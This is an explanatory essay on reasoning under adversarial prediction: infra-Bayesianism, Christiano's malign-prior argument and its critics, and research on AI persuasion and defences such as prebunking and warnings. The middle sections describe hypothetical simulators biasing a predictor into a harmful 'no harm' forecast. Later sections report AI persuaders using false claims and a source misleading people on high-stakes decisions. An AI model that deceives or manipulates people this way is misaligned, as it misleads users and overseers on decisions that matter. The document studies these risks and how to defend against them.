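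Planning for the worst case seems to give the wrong result in Newcomb's problem. If the worst case is that the opaque box is empty, a player gets nothing by one-boxing and $1,000 by two-boxing. But in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the player can't one-box and find the box empty. Kosoy and Appel represent this by treating an impossible combination as infinitely good, an outcome they call Nirvana:

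| Choice | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent never counts on reaching Nirvana, because she looks only at the worst result in each row. Nirvana therefore removes the cases in which the predictor is wrong. As a result, she takes one box without having to assign a probability to what the predictor did or to her own choice.

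In return, she is guaranteed only a minimum result. If a true partial hypothesis guarantees her nothing in odd rounds, the theory doesn't guarantee that she will notice an opportunity there. She may also have no definite forecast. If asked how likely Ben is to play heads in the next odd round, she can say only that the probability is between 0 and 1. To keep her later choices consistent with her original plan, she has to conditionalize every distribution in her set and also keep track of what she stood to gain if things had turned out differently.

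### What is in dispute

A defender of ordinary Bayesian reasoning can say that Ben only needed a better prior. Suppose he had given a credence of 0.01 to the hypothesis that Ann would start with heads and then copy his first move, and had scaled down his other credences. After two rounds, he would have given tails a probability of about 55%, so he would have played heads in the third round and won. On this view, a Bayesian who expects others to react to her needs only to include hypotheses about how they react in her prior, and then conditionalize.

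That is correct for Ben. But Ann has now seen him play tails, tails and heads, so she, instead of Ben, becomes certain that she is facing a coin. If she keeps playing tails, he will win every round. Enlarging her prior as well would change her best reply, and Ben might then need a larger prior.

The proposals differ in which part of the Bayesian picture they change:

| Approach | Updating rule | Prior | Computing power |
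|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes with feedback | conditionalization | must happen to include the other player's strategy | enough to work out what every hypothesis implies |
| Reflective oracle | conditionalization | covers every strategy that uses the oracle | more than any computer has |
| Logical induction | prices that change with thought as well as evidence | none of the usual kind | finite but enormous |
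| Infra-Bayesianism | conditionalization adapted to sets | partial hypotheses | depends on the hypotheses |

Nachbar's players have unlimited computing power and conditionalize without error. The problem is their priors, and changing only the updating rule wouldn't fix it. The defender of Bayes is therefore right that these games don't discredit conditionalization. But two cautious players who follow the advice to include the feedback still need a way to choose priors that fit each other, and Nachbar proved that no even-handed method can work in games like matching pennies.

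Limited computing time is a separate problem. Even if the Bayesian's prior gives weight to the right program for Ben, she can't conditionalize on his moves until she knows what that program would have done. Logical induction addresses this problem, which a better prior would not solve.

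## Could a merely possible superintelligence bias a predictor?

Ben couldn't learn to predict Ann because his prior left out her strategy. A prior that included everything a computer program could do might seem to solve this. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described one in the 1960s. As Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* explains, his predictor starts with a mixture of all computable probability distributions and updates it by Bayes's rule.

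The data are a string of 0s and 1s, such as the readings of a sensor. Every program that reproduces the data so far counts as a hypothesis, with a weight of

2^(−length of the program in bits)

Each extra bit therefore halves a program's weight. Suppose that only three programs reproduce the data. A 10-bit program prints 0 next, while a 12-bit program and a 13-bit program both print 1. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, so the predictor gives 1 a probability of 3/11, or about 27%. If the next digit is 1, the predictor drops the shortest program and divides its credence between the other two.

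A program's length depends on the programming language, so each language has its own version of the prior. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight, so a short program that simulates a universe for billions of years gets more weight than a slightly longer one that finishes in a second. No computer can calculate the predictions exactly, and *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes the method as a theoretical ideal.

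### A limit on the total error

Suppose the data come from a program K bits long. The program's starting weight of 2^(−K) is a grain of truth that limits the predictor's errors, just as Ann's limited her errors about Ben. The product of the probabilities the predictor gives to the actual digits is never less than 2^(−K), so it can give the actual digit a probability of 50% or less no more than K times, however long the data continue.

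More generally, we can define the predictor's loss on each digit as −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual digit. The loss is 1 bit if p is 50% and about 10 bits if p is 0.1%. The total loss never exceeds K bits.

This guarantee is excellent for someone who cares about average accuracy. If K is 5,000, the predictor will favour the wrong digit at most 5,000 times in an endless series. But the bound doesn't limit when these errors occur. If one prediction a year matters far more than the rest, 5,000 errors are enough to make every important prediction wrong for 5,000 years.

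### Programs that contain intelligent life

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the errors might fall on exactly those predictions. He called the prior *malign* because some of the programs in it would contain intelligent beings trying to manipulate whoever used it. Unlike the hypnotist, who had to meet the investor to tamper with her beliefs, these beings don't have to exist. The predictor gives weight to what a program would print, even if no one ever runs it.

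*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. **Some short programs contain universes with intelligent life.** In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule decides which cells of a grid are "alive" at each step, and complicated patterns can develop. Xu guesses that 6 bytes could state the rule, 8 could describe a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 could say which cell to read as the program's output. Allowing for error, he puts the total at between 10 and 1,000 bytes.
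2. **Some of these beings want to influence other universes.** If they discover that their own physics is simple, they can infer that their behaviour affects the predictions of anyone who uses Solomonoff's prior.
3. **They can control what their program prints.** They work out which parts of their universe a short program would be likely to read, and write their message there.
4. **They reproduce the data faithfully until an important decision, then deviate.** A program that contradicts the data loses all its weight, so they have a reason to be accurate until then.
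5. **Their program is shorter than the honest one.** The honest program simulates our universe and reads the right sensor.

Xu argues that step 4 doesn't make their program longer, even though "predict correctly, then lie" is a more complicated instruction than "predict correctly", because nobody has to write the lie into the program. The program contains only the physics, the starting pattern and the rule for reading the output, and the beings who evolve inside it think of lying for themselves.

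The last step is the hardest to establish. The honest program needs many bits to pick out one sensor from everything in the universe. The beings can ignore sensors that affect nothing they care about, which saves about 10 bits if one sensor in 1,000 feeds an important decision. Xu thinks they would also concentrate on the one universe in a million to a billion whose version of the prior favours them, saving another 20 to 30 bits. Christiano accepts that an honest program could also look for important data, but it would have to define "important" in its own code, while the beings already know what is important to them.

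### What ten bits are worth

Suppose a laboratory has built a powerful machine and asks the predictor whether it will do harm once they switch it on. The honest program is 5,000 bits long and correctly predicts harm. Simulators in another universe would benefit from the machine, and a 4,990-bit program containing them has matched every reading of the laboratory's sensors so far. It now predicts that all will be well. The odds in its favour are

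2^(−4,990) / 2^(−5,000) = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

The predictor therefore gives "no harm" a probability of 99.9%, and the laboratory switches the machine on. When the sensors report harm, the predictor drops the simulators' program, but the harm has already happened. The mistake uses 10 bits of the predictor's 5,000-bit allowance.

The simulators could instead sway several decisions by having different copies of themselves deviate at different times. With the same advantage, copies holding half their total weight could deviate at the first decision, copies holding half of the remaining weight at the second, and so on. The predictor would then give the wrong answer a probability of about 50% at each of ten decisions.

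### A version without program lengths

David Matolcsi published a simpler version in 2024, in which the predictor only has to think that it is probably in a simulation. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a page that collects variations on Christiano's argument, lists it under a title that describes Xu's version as a special case.

In his story, humanity is in a dispute with aliens and asks a superintelligent predictor whether the president will be satisfied in ten years if humanity goes to war, and whether the president will be satisfied then if it gives in. By ordinary reasoning, war would turn out well and giving in would turn out badly. But the predictor reasons that a short simulation containing only itself and its observations would take little compute to run. If it estimates that there are 999 such simulations for every real decision of this kind, it will assign a probability of only 0.1% to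 the war, the aliens and the president being real.

In a simulation, the simulators decide whether the president is satisfied. If the predictor thinks that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, it will expect them to reward giving in, so it will predict that giving in will satisfy the president. The simulators would want a predictor in the real world to reason this way, so that a few simulations that take little computation could influence how a real war ends.

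This version doesn't depend on a preference for short programs, and the simulators could live in a universe much like ours. But the predictor has to estimate what they want. If it assigned equal probability to their rewarding either choice, the possibility of a simulation wouldn't favour one over the other. Matolcsi answers that simulators with different aims would all like us to hand power to a system that works out what simulators want and then does it.

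Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, also thinks the danger goes beyond Solomonoff's prior. In a comment on Xu's essay, she traces it to an agent that prefers simple explanations, uses hypotheses that directly describe its own observations, and is intelligent enough to reason about what other universes contain. Such an agent may ask why it finds itself in an important position, and "somebody is simulating important positions" is a simple answer.

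### Can the simulators get a message out?

No experiment bears on any of these arguments. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction or knows the program lengths that would show whether simulators have an advantage. The debate is therefore about whether the story is coherent and how plausible each step is.

Michael Cohen objected to the third step. A program's inhabitants can't see what it prints or tell which events in their universe it is reading. For every program that prints 1 when a certain cell is alive, there is an equally short one that prints 0. Inhabitants who want to send a 1 therefore can't know whether to make that cell alive or dead, and they never find out whether they succeeded. Cohen thought they would do better to carry on as normal, because if somebody is using their program, it must already be printing the right data.

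Christiano replied that most attempts would fail, but that the honest program has the same problem. Very few ways of reading a universe pick out a particular camera on Earth. Simulators can put the same message in many places, including those that a short rule is most likely to read. To illustrate, he supposed that a fraction 2^(−1,000) of all reading rules pick out a given camera, while 2^(−600) pick out the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. The simulators would then be 400 bits ahead.

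Christiano is right that the simulators' chance of success matters only relative to the honest program's. But he made up both figures, and he admits that the camera has some advantages. It comes early in history, when there are fewer other things a program could pick out by mistake.

Cohen also argued that sensible beings wouldn't devote much effort to a project whose effects they can neither predict nor observe. Christiano answered that they might pursue it with a probability of only 1%, which would mean a penalty of about 7 bits for their program. Cohen objected that Christiano keeps relying on the beings to act at random where a reasonable agent wouldn't. A penalty of a few bits for each such choice could cancel the advantage that their intelligence was supposed to give them.

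### Costs and rivals

The simulators would also need enormous computing power to find out who uses the prior and for which decisions, and they could use that power for things they value more directly. Xu replies that they would need to do this computation roughly once and could then influence many universes. However, they would need much more computing power if they had to reconstruct other universes' histories in detail. Xu suggests that a user could exploit this by letting precise historical data determine which version of the prior she uses, so nobody could tell in advance which version to target.

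She could also use a *speed prior*, which gives less weight to slow programs. A program that must run until life evolves and studies other universes is very slow, so this prior should give the simulators much less weight. It may not exclude them, since a fast program can still search for another program and run it, and that program may have its own aims.

If many civilizations try to influence the same decision in different directions, their efforts might not cancel out, because a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that one civilization could dominate. A program ten bits shorter than its nearest rival has about 1,000 times the weight. Even 100 equally simple civilizations could avoid cancelling each other if each acted with a probability of 1%. Each would then expect a hundredth of the total influence, which is equivalent to making its program about 7 bits longer. This requires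 the strong assumption that they would all follow the same plan without being able to communicate.

### A predictor that nobody can run

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a more basic problem. The simulators live inside a computer program, so they can't compute Solomonoff's prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They can only simulate people who use some practical substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs, because simulating entire universes takes too long. The simulators' own program is extremely slow, so it would have very little weight. Their influence would therefore be limited to Solomonoff's prior, which nobody uses.

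The simulators may also see which of their actions the predictor reads only after they have performed it. If the people they simulate use a predictor that considers the simulators' own program, the simulation contains a copy of the simulators running their own simulation, and each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it.

A commenter replies that manipulators don't need a perfect copy of their target. If a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess what will make her seem trustworthy without simulating the government or the other nine. Theorists also often study an idealized method first and correct for practical limits later. But nostalgebraist answers that some idealizations give completely wrong results. For example, an engineer who ignores the thin layer of slow air next to an aeroplane's wing will get the forces on the whole wing badly wrong.

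The objection is strong against the original argument, which relies on slow programs having as much weight as fast ones of the same length. Xu accepts that the argument may not matter in practice because the prior is so hard to compute, though he mentions that Christiano makes a similar claim about neural networks. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Matolcsi's version, because his predictor only has to make reasonable guesses about what exists, as people do when they wonder whether they are in a simulation.

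### What changed Wyeth's mind

Cole Wyeth, the lead author of the 2025 paper on reflective oracles, used to reject the malign-prior argument. He thought that if an ideal reasoner took the possibility of a simulation seriously, we should too, and that it would then be wrong to call this an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he says his view changed because of conversations with several researchers, particularly Sam Eisenstat, who devised the untrollable prior.

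He was persuaded because Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that its data will come from a predictor's sensors. The data could just as well describe the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. We know that anything making predictions about our universe must be part of it, so we aren't surprised that the data come from a camera attached to a robot. Solomonoff induction needs extra bits to specify this fact. A hypothesis with simulators who care only about decision-makers already implies most of it, so it needs fewer extra bits. Wyeth compares this to someone who finds it so unlikely that she is a thinking being rather than a rock that she concludes a thinking being must have made her.

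Wei Dai, whose argument Wyeth quotes, adds that a civilization could run a trillion simulations of the same planet. If each had about the same weight as the real planet, the simulations together would far outweigh it. This assumes that a program can specify each simulation in as few bits as it needs for the planet. If it has to pick one out by number, the number takes about 40 bits, since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion, and the advantage of having so many simulations disappears.

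Wyeth still has many doubts, because the argument depends on many conditions. The simulators' universe must be simple and must produce life without being instructed to. Life also has to appear fairly early, because specifying a very late moment may take many bits. The universe's inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have plenty of computing power and perhaps coordinate with rivals they can hardly reason about. The predictor's universe must also be computable, and the predictor must be able to work out what the simulators want.

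Each important moment that passes without interference is also evidence that the simulators aren't there. Wyeth thinks the predictor should eventually learn this, but perhaps only after many years in which the possibility of simulators affects its predictions at important moments. He concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but if he had to guess, he would say the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

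### Refusing to be influenced

The simulators imitate the sensors of the laboratory's director to change somebody's decisions. They would have no reason to do this if she would never act on a forecast that depended on them. Xu considers a general form of this reply, in which nobody gains by trying to influence the prior if people in every universe conclude that it is malign and refuse to use it. The reply fails if some people don't notice the danger, or have so much computing power that they start relying on the prior as soon as they discover it.

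In the comments on Wyeth's essay, one reader defends the individual version and suggests that malign priors are more a problem for decision theory than for belief. Another answers that the director needs beliefs before she can decide, and that a malign hypothesis would look to her like any other belief. If the predictor gives a 99.9% chance of no harm, she may be unable to tell that this is the kind of forecast she resolved to ignore.

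Her policy can affect what she should believe only if the simulators predict her well and their sole aim is to influence her. A program counts as a hypothesis only if it reproduces her data. If the simulators foresee that she will ignore them and so don't imitate her sensors, their program will print something else and lose all its weight. The odds of 1,024 to 1 would then never arise. Like the player in Newcomb's problem, she can treat her own disposition as evidence of what somebody else has done. But her policy gives people who simulate her out of curiosity no reason to stop.

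Matolcsi's remedy concerns only action. He recommends weighting each possibility by both its probability and how much depends on the decision. Suppose there are 999 simulations for every real case, but a real decision affects a million times as much as a simulated one. The real case then counts for about 1,000 times as much as all the simulations together, so humanity should do what would work best if the aliens are real.

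But the predictor's forecast wouldn't change, and people who saw only the forecast couldn't apply these weights themselves. They would have to ask the predictor what will happen if the situation isn't a simulation. To answer, the predictor would need a precise rule for telling which of its hypotheses are simulations, and such a rule is hard to write.

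## Which habits protect beliefs from a stronger predictor or persuader?

People deal every day with salesmen, campaigners and chatbots that know more than they do or argue better. One tradition of advice compares careful thinking to hand-washing, which protects other people as well as oneself. Salamon and Rayhawk (2009) made this comparison in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better. They wanted habits of *epistemic hygiene* that would help accurate beliefs spread and keep inaccurate ones contained, even when nobody knows which are which.

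Sotala (2012), in *What epistemic hygiene norms should there be?*, credits them with coining "epistemic hygiene". A sceptics' blog had already used "cognitive hygiene" in *The Well-Insulated Belief* (2007) to mean an individual's respect for evidence and logic, and some people also use "epistemic hygiene" in that sense.

Salamon and Rayhawk considered a habit of passing on only what people have checked themselves. This would stop a group from believing something mainly because its members keep hearing it from each other. But they thought the rule sounded "extremely costly", since people can check only a tiny share of what they believe. They were more hopeful about Rolf Nelson's suggestion that people distinguish their *impressions*, which rest on evidence they have verified themselves, from their *beliefs*, which also take account of what others think.

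Suppose a persuader gives a woman evidence that is three times as likely if his claim is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. Her credence rises from 50% to 75%. She tells two friends, who believe her. A newcomer who hears the claim from all three and thinks they are independent witnesses will multiply his odds by 27 and reach 96%. If the friends say they are only repeating what she told them, he will stop at 75%. A reply to Sotala's post recommends another essay by Salamon and Rayhawk, on sharing "likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs".

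This habit gives less protection if the persuader talks to all three separately, because their separate impressions then all come from one source.

### How persuasive a machine can be

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far human and AI persuaders can shift people's opinions. People rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each kind of human persuader moved people, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

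| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In another experiment, canvassers and an AI encouraged people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

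The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People's feeling that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

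The participants were paid volunteers typing to strangers. The proposals had no agreed right answer, so the results show how far an AI can shift people's opinions but not how often it leaves them mistaken.

### Protecting a forecast

The surest way to stop people from reacting to a forecast is to keep it hidden until the outcome is known. A political analyst can seal her forecast in an envelope, leave it with a friend and open it after the polls close. Since no voter has seen the forecast, it can't have influenced the vote, and her Brier score will reflect only how well she predicts. Training an oracle only on answers that nobody has read relies on the same idea.

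However, a sealed forecast can't warn anyone, and sealing it only stops people who would have to read the forecast to know what it says. Oakes's opponent could work it out from the forecaster's method. The analyst may also reveal her forecast by selling her shares the day before the election.

Keeping score tells a forecaster how well she predicts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which some people, called superforecasters, consistently beat their peers in prediction tournaments. But those tournaments didn't test resistance to persuasion, and Dawid's well-calibrated weather forecasters had no opponent, so neither example shows that keeping score makes anyone harder to manipulate.

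Someone who has to publish a forecast should state whether it accounts for how people will react to it. The water company could announce a 53% chance of a shortage if customers respond as it expects, and an 80% chance if nobody saves water. Customers would then know that the first figure is the prediction and the second is the warning. But the accuracy of the first figure depends on how well the company knows its customers. Even a correct forecast can do harm, like the one that gave a bank a 94% chance of failing.

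### Preparing for a persuader

Suppose a couple's roof is leaking. A surveyor found two cracked tiles, and the couple think there is a 70% chance that a repair will be enough. Tomorrow they will meet a roofer who would rather sell them a new roof.

Before the roofer arrives, they can write down the 70% and their reason for it. If their credence is 20% after the meeting, the note will remind them to ask what changed. Perhaps he showed them a rotten beam. If they remember only how sure he sounded, he may have changed their minds without giving them much evidence. The note doesn't show which opinion was right, and people can't always explain a reasonable change of mind, as when the shopkeeper changed hers after looking at cloth by candlelight. Also, if the roofer reads the note, he learns which argument to attack.

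People can also wait before signing anything. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the policies a third time. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Urgent decisions, such as whether to repair a leaking roof, usually can't wait that long, though, and people presumably forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

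If they decide in advance what would change their minds, they will find it harder to treat whatever the roofer shows them as a reason to buy. They might agree that rot in two beams would lower their credence in a repair to 20%, and that anything less would raise it to 80%. If they think rot in two beams has a one-in-six chance, the weighted average of these figures is 70%, which should match their current credence. A roofer who knows their rule can go straight to the two dampest beams to meet it, as the prosecutor aimed for the judge's threshold. He may also find something they never considered, such as asbestos, that should change their minds.

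The couple should therefore ask how he chose what to show them. Photographs of two rotten beams are weaker evidence if he looked at forty. Before he climbs up, they could pick four places and ask for a photograph of each, whatever it shows, so that he doesn't control the selection. This is harder with an AI, which can draw on a vast number of true claims. A user can ask how it chose them, but she would have to trust its answer too.

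It also helps to prefer claims one can check. The couple can push a screwdriver into a beam that the roofer calls soft, but they can't test his statement that roofs of this age rarely last another winter. Since people are so bad at sensing false claims, they have to do the checking and not just feel reassured that they could. Nobody can check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation, but a random sample may be enough. If 10 of the 37 are false, the chance of finding at least one by checking three is

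1 − (27/37 × 26/36 × 25/35) ≈ 62%

Checking five raises it to 81%. No amount of checking would have exposed the troll, who proved only real theorems.

### Do training and warnings help?

Psychologists have tested a similar habit by telling people to consider why the opposite of their opinion might be true. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, this instruction partly offset an *anchor*, an initial figure that pulls later judgements towards it. Among people with a high anchor, it lowered the stated likelihood of using a supplier again from 74% to 68%, but some of their other ratings didn't change significantly. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, 293 people judged an innocent suspect. Telling them to try to falsify their beliefs didn't make their ratings of his guilt more accurate.

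Even when the method works, people may simply be settling midway between their first opinion and its opposite, a possibility that *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* mentions. That would help someone whom a persuader has pushed too far, but make someone who was rightly confident less accurate.

Researchers have done many more trials of *inoculation*, also called *prebunking*. They warn people about a manipulative technique, show them a harmless example and explain what is wrong with it. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports six randomized experiments with 6,464 people. Short videos improved recognition of the techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. When the researchers showed two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, the effect was much smaller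 and fell just short of the minimum they had decided in advance would be worthwhile.

An Instagram trial looks more impressive, but its evidence is limited. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) found that 60% of people who had seen a 19-second video recognized emotional manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of a control group. The gap was about the same five months later. However, only about 1% of users responded, and Instagram didn't allow full randomization. The test also used only one headline, which was manipulative, so a person who had become suspicious of everything would have passed.

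Researchers mainly disagree about whether inoculation makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group, so they might share a flaw, such as using examples of misinformation that are unrealistically easy to spot. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that an earlier reanalysis of experiments with one inoculation game found, in all but two cases, that players became more suspicious but not more discerning. A new test with Indian headlines also found no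 improvement in discernment.

Learning to recognize a manipulation technique also doesn't necessarily help people recognize falsehoods. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, a video helped people spot emotional manipulation but not tell true content from false. They got better at telling true from false only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy, and they improved by believing more of the true content. Such training seems poorly suited to resisting the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which didn't need emotional manipulation to persuade people.

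A direct warning about the persuader has done better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss political questions with an AI instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some read a short notice that such systems can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no significant further difference.

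The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Its 48% figure is an average of percentage reductions. The average reduction in points was about 2 on a 100-point scale, while people without the warning moved by about 8. The warning barely affected general trust in AI, which fell by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points. But the experiments didn't test whether people who had read the warning also rejected good arguments.

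### What distrust costs

A person who ignores all better-informed sources is safe from manipulation by them but learns nothing from them. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people. In the United States and Poland, these interventions mostly reduced belief in both false and true claims. The effects were not significant in Hong Kong, and those in the United States had disappeared a week later.

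Too much scepticism leads people to make more mistakes, because most of what they read is true. Suppose a woman sees 95 true headlines and 5 false ones, and believes 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. She rejects 19 true headlines and believes 2 false ones, which makes 21 mistakes. If a warning lowers the rates to 75% and 30%, she makes about 25. People may already be too sceptical. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, collected 303 results from 67 papers. In 298 of those results, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, but in 203 they made more errors about true news than about false news.

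How much manipulation a person should tolerate depends on how much better the source is when it is honest. Let a be the proportion of yes-or-no questions she gets right on her own, h the proportion the source gets right when honest, and k the proportion it gets right when manipulating her. If it manipulates her in a proportion m of cases, following it beats ignoring it when

(1 − m)h + mk > a

or, if h is greater than k,

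m < (h − a)/(h − k)

Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time on her own, and a source is right 90% of the time when it is honest. If its manipulative answers are always wrong, she should follow it as long as it manipulates her in fewer than a third of cases. If those answers instead push one option regardless of the truth and are right half the time by luck, the limit rises to 75%.

But she shouldn't be as confident as the source is. If it deliberately answers wrongly in 20% of cases, its answers are right 72% of the time. If her own judgement disagrees with its answer and their errors are independent, she should be only about 63% confident in that answer.

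The calculation changes if the source manipulates her only when it matters, as the simulators would. Imagine 100 decisions, of which 90 are worth £10 each if she gets them right and 10 are worth £1,000 each. The source is honest about the small ones and always wrong about the large ones:

| Policy | Right answers | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the source | 81 | £810 |
| Always ignore it | 60 | £6,540 |
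| Follow it only on small decisions | 87 | £6,810 |

A manipulation rate of 10% looks harmless under the earlier formula, which treated all decisions as equally important. Here, always following the source gives her many more right answers than ignoring it, but costs her more than £5,700.

She can't tell when the source is manipulating her by how convincing it is. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), AI systems were better than paid human persuaders at leading people to both right and wrong answers. She also can't tell from its record on small decisions. She can save her checking for the large ones, but the source may have more reason to mislead her on others. A shopping assistant that favours one manufacturer might mislead her about every £10 purchase and give her excellent advice about her mortgage.
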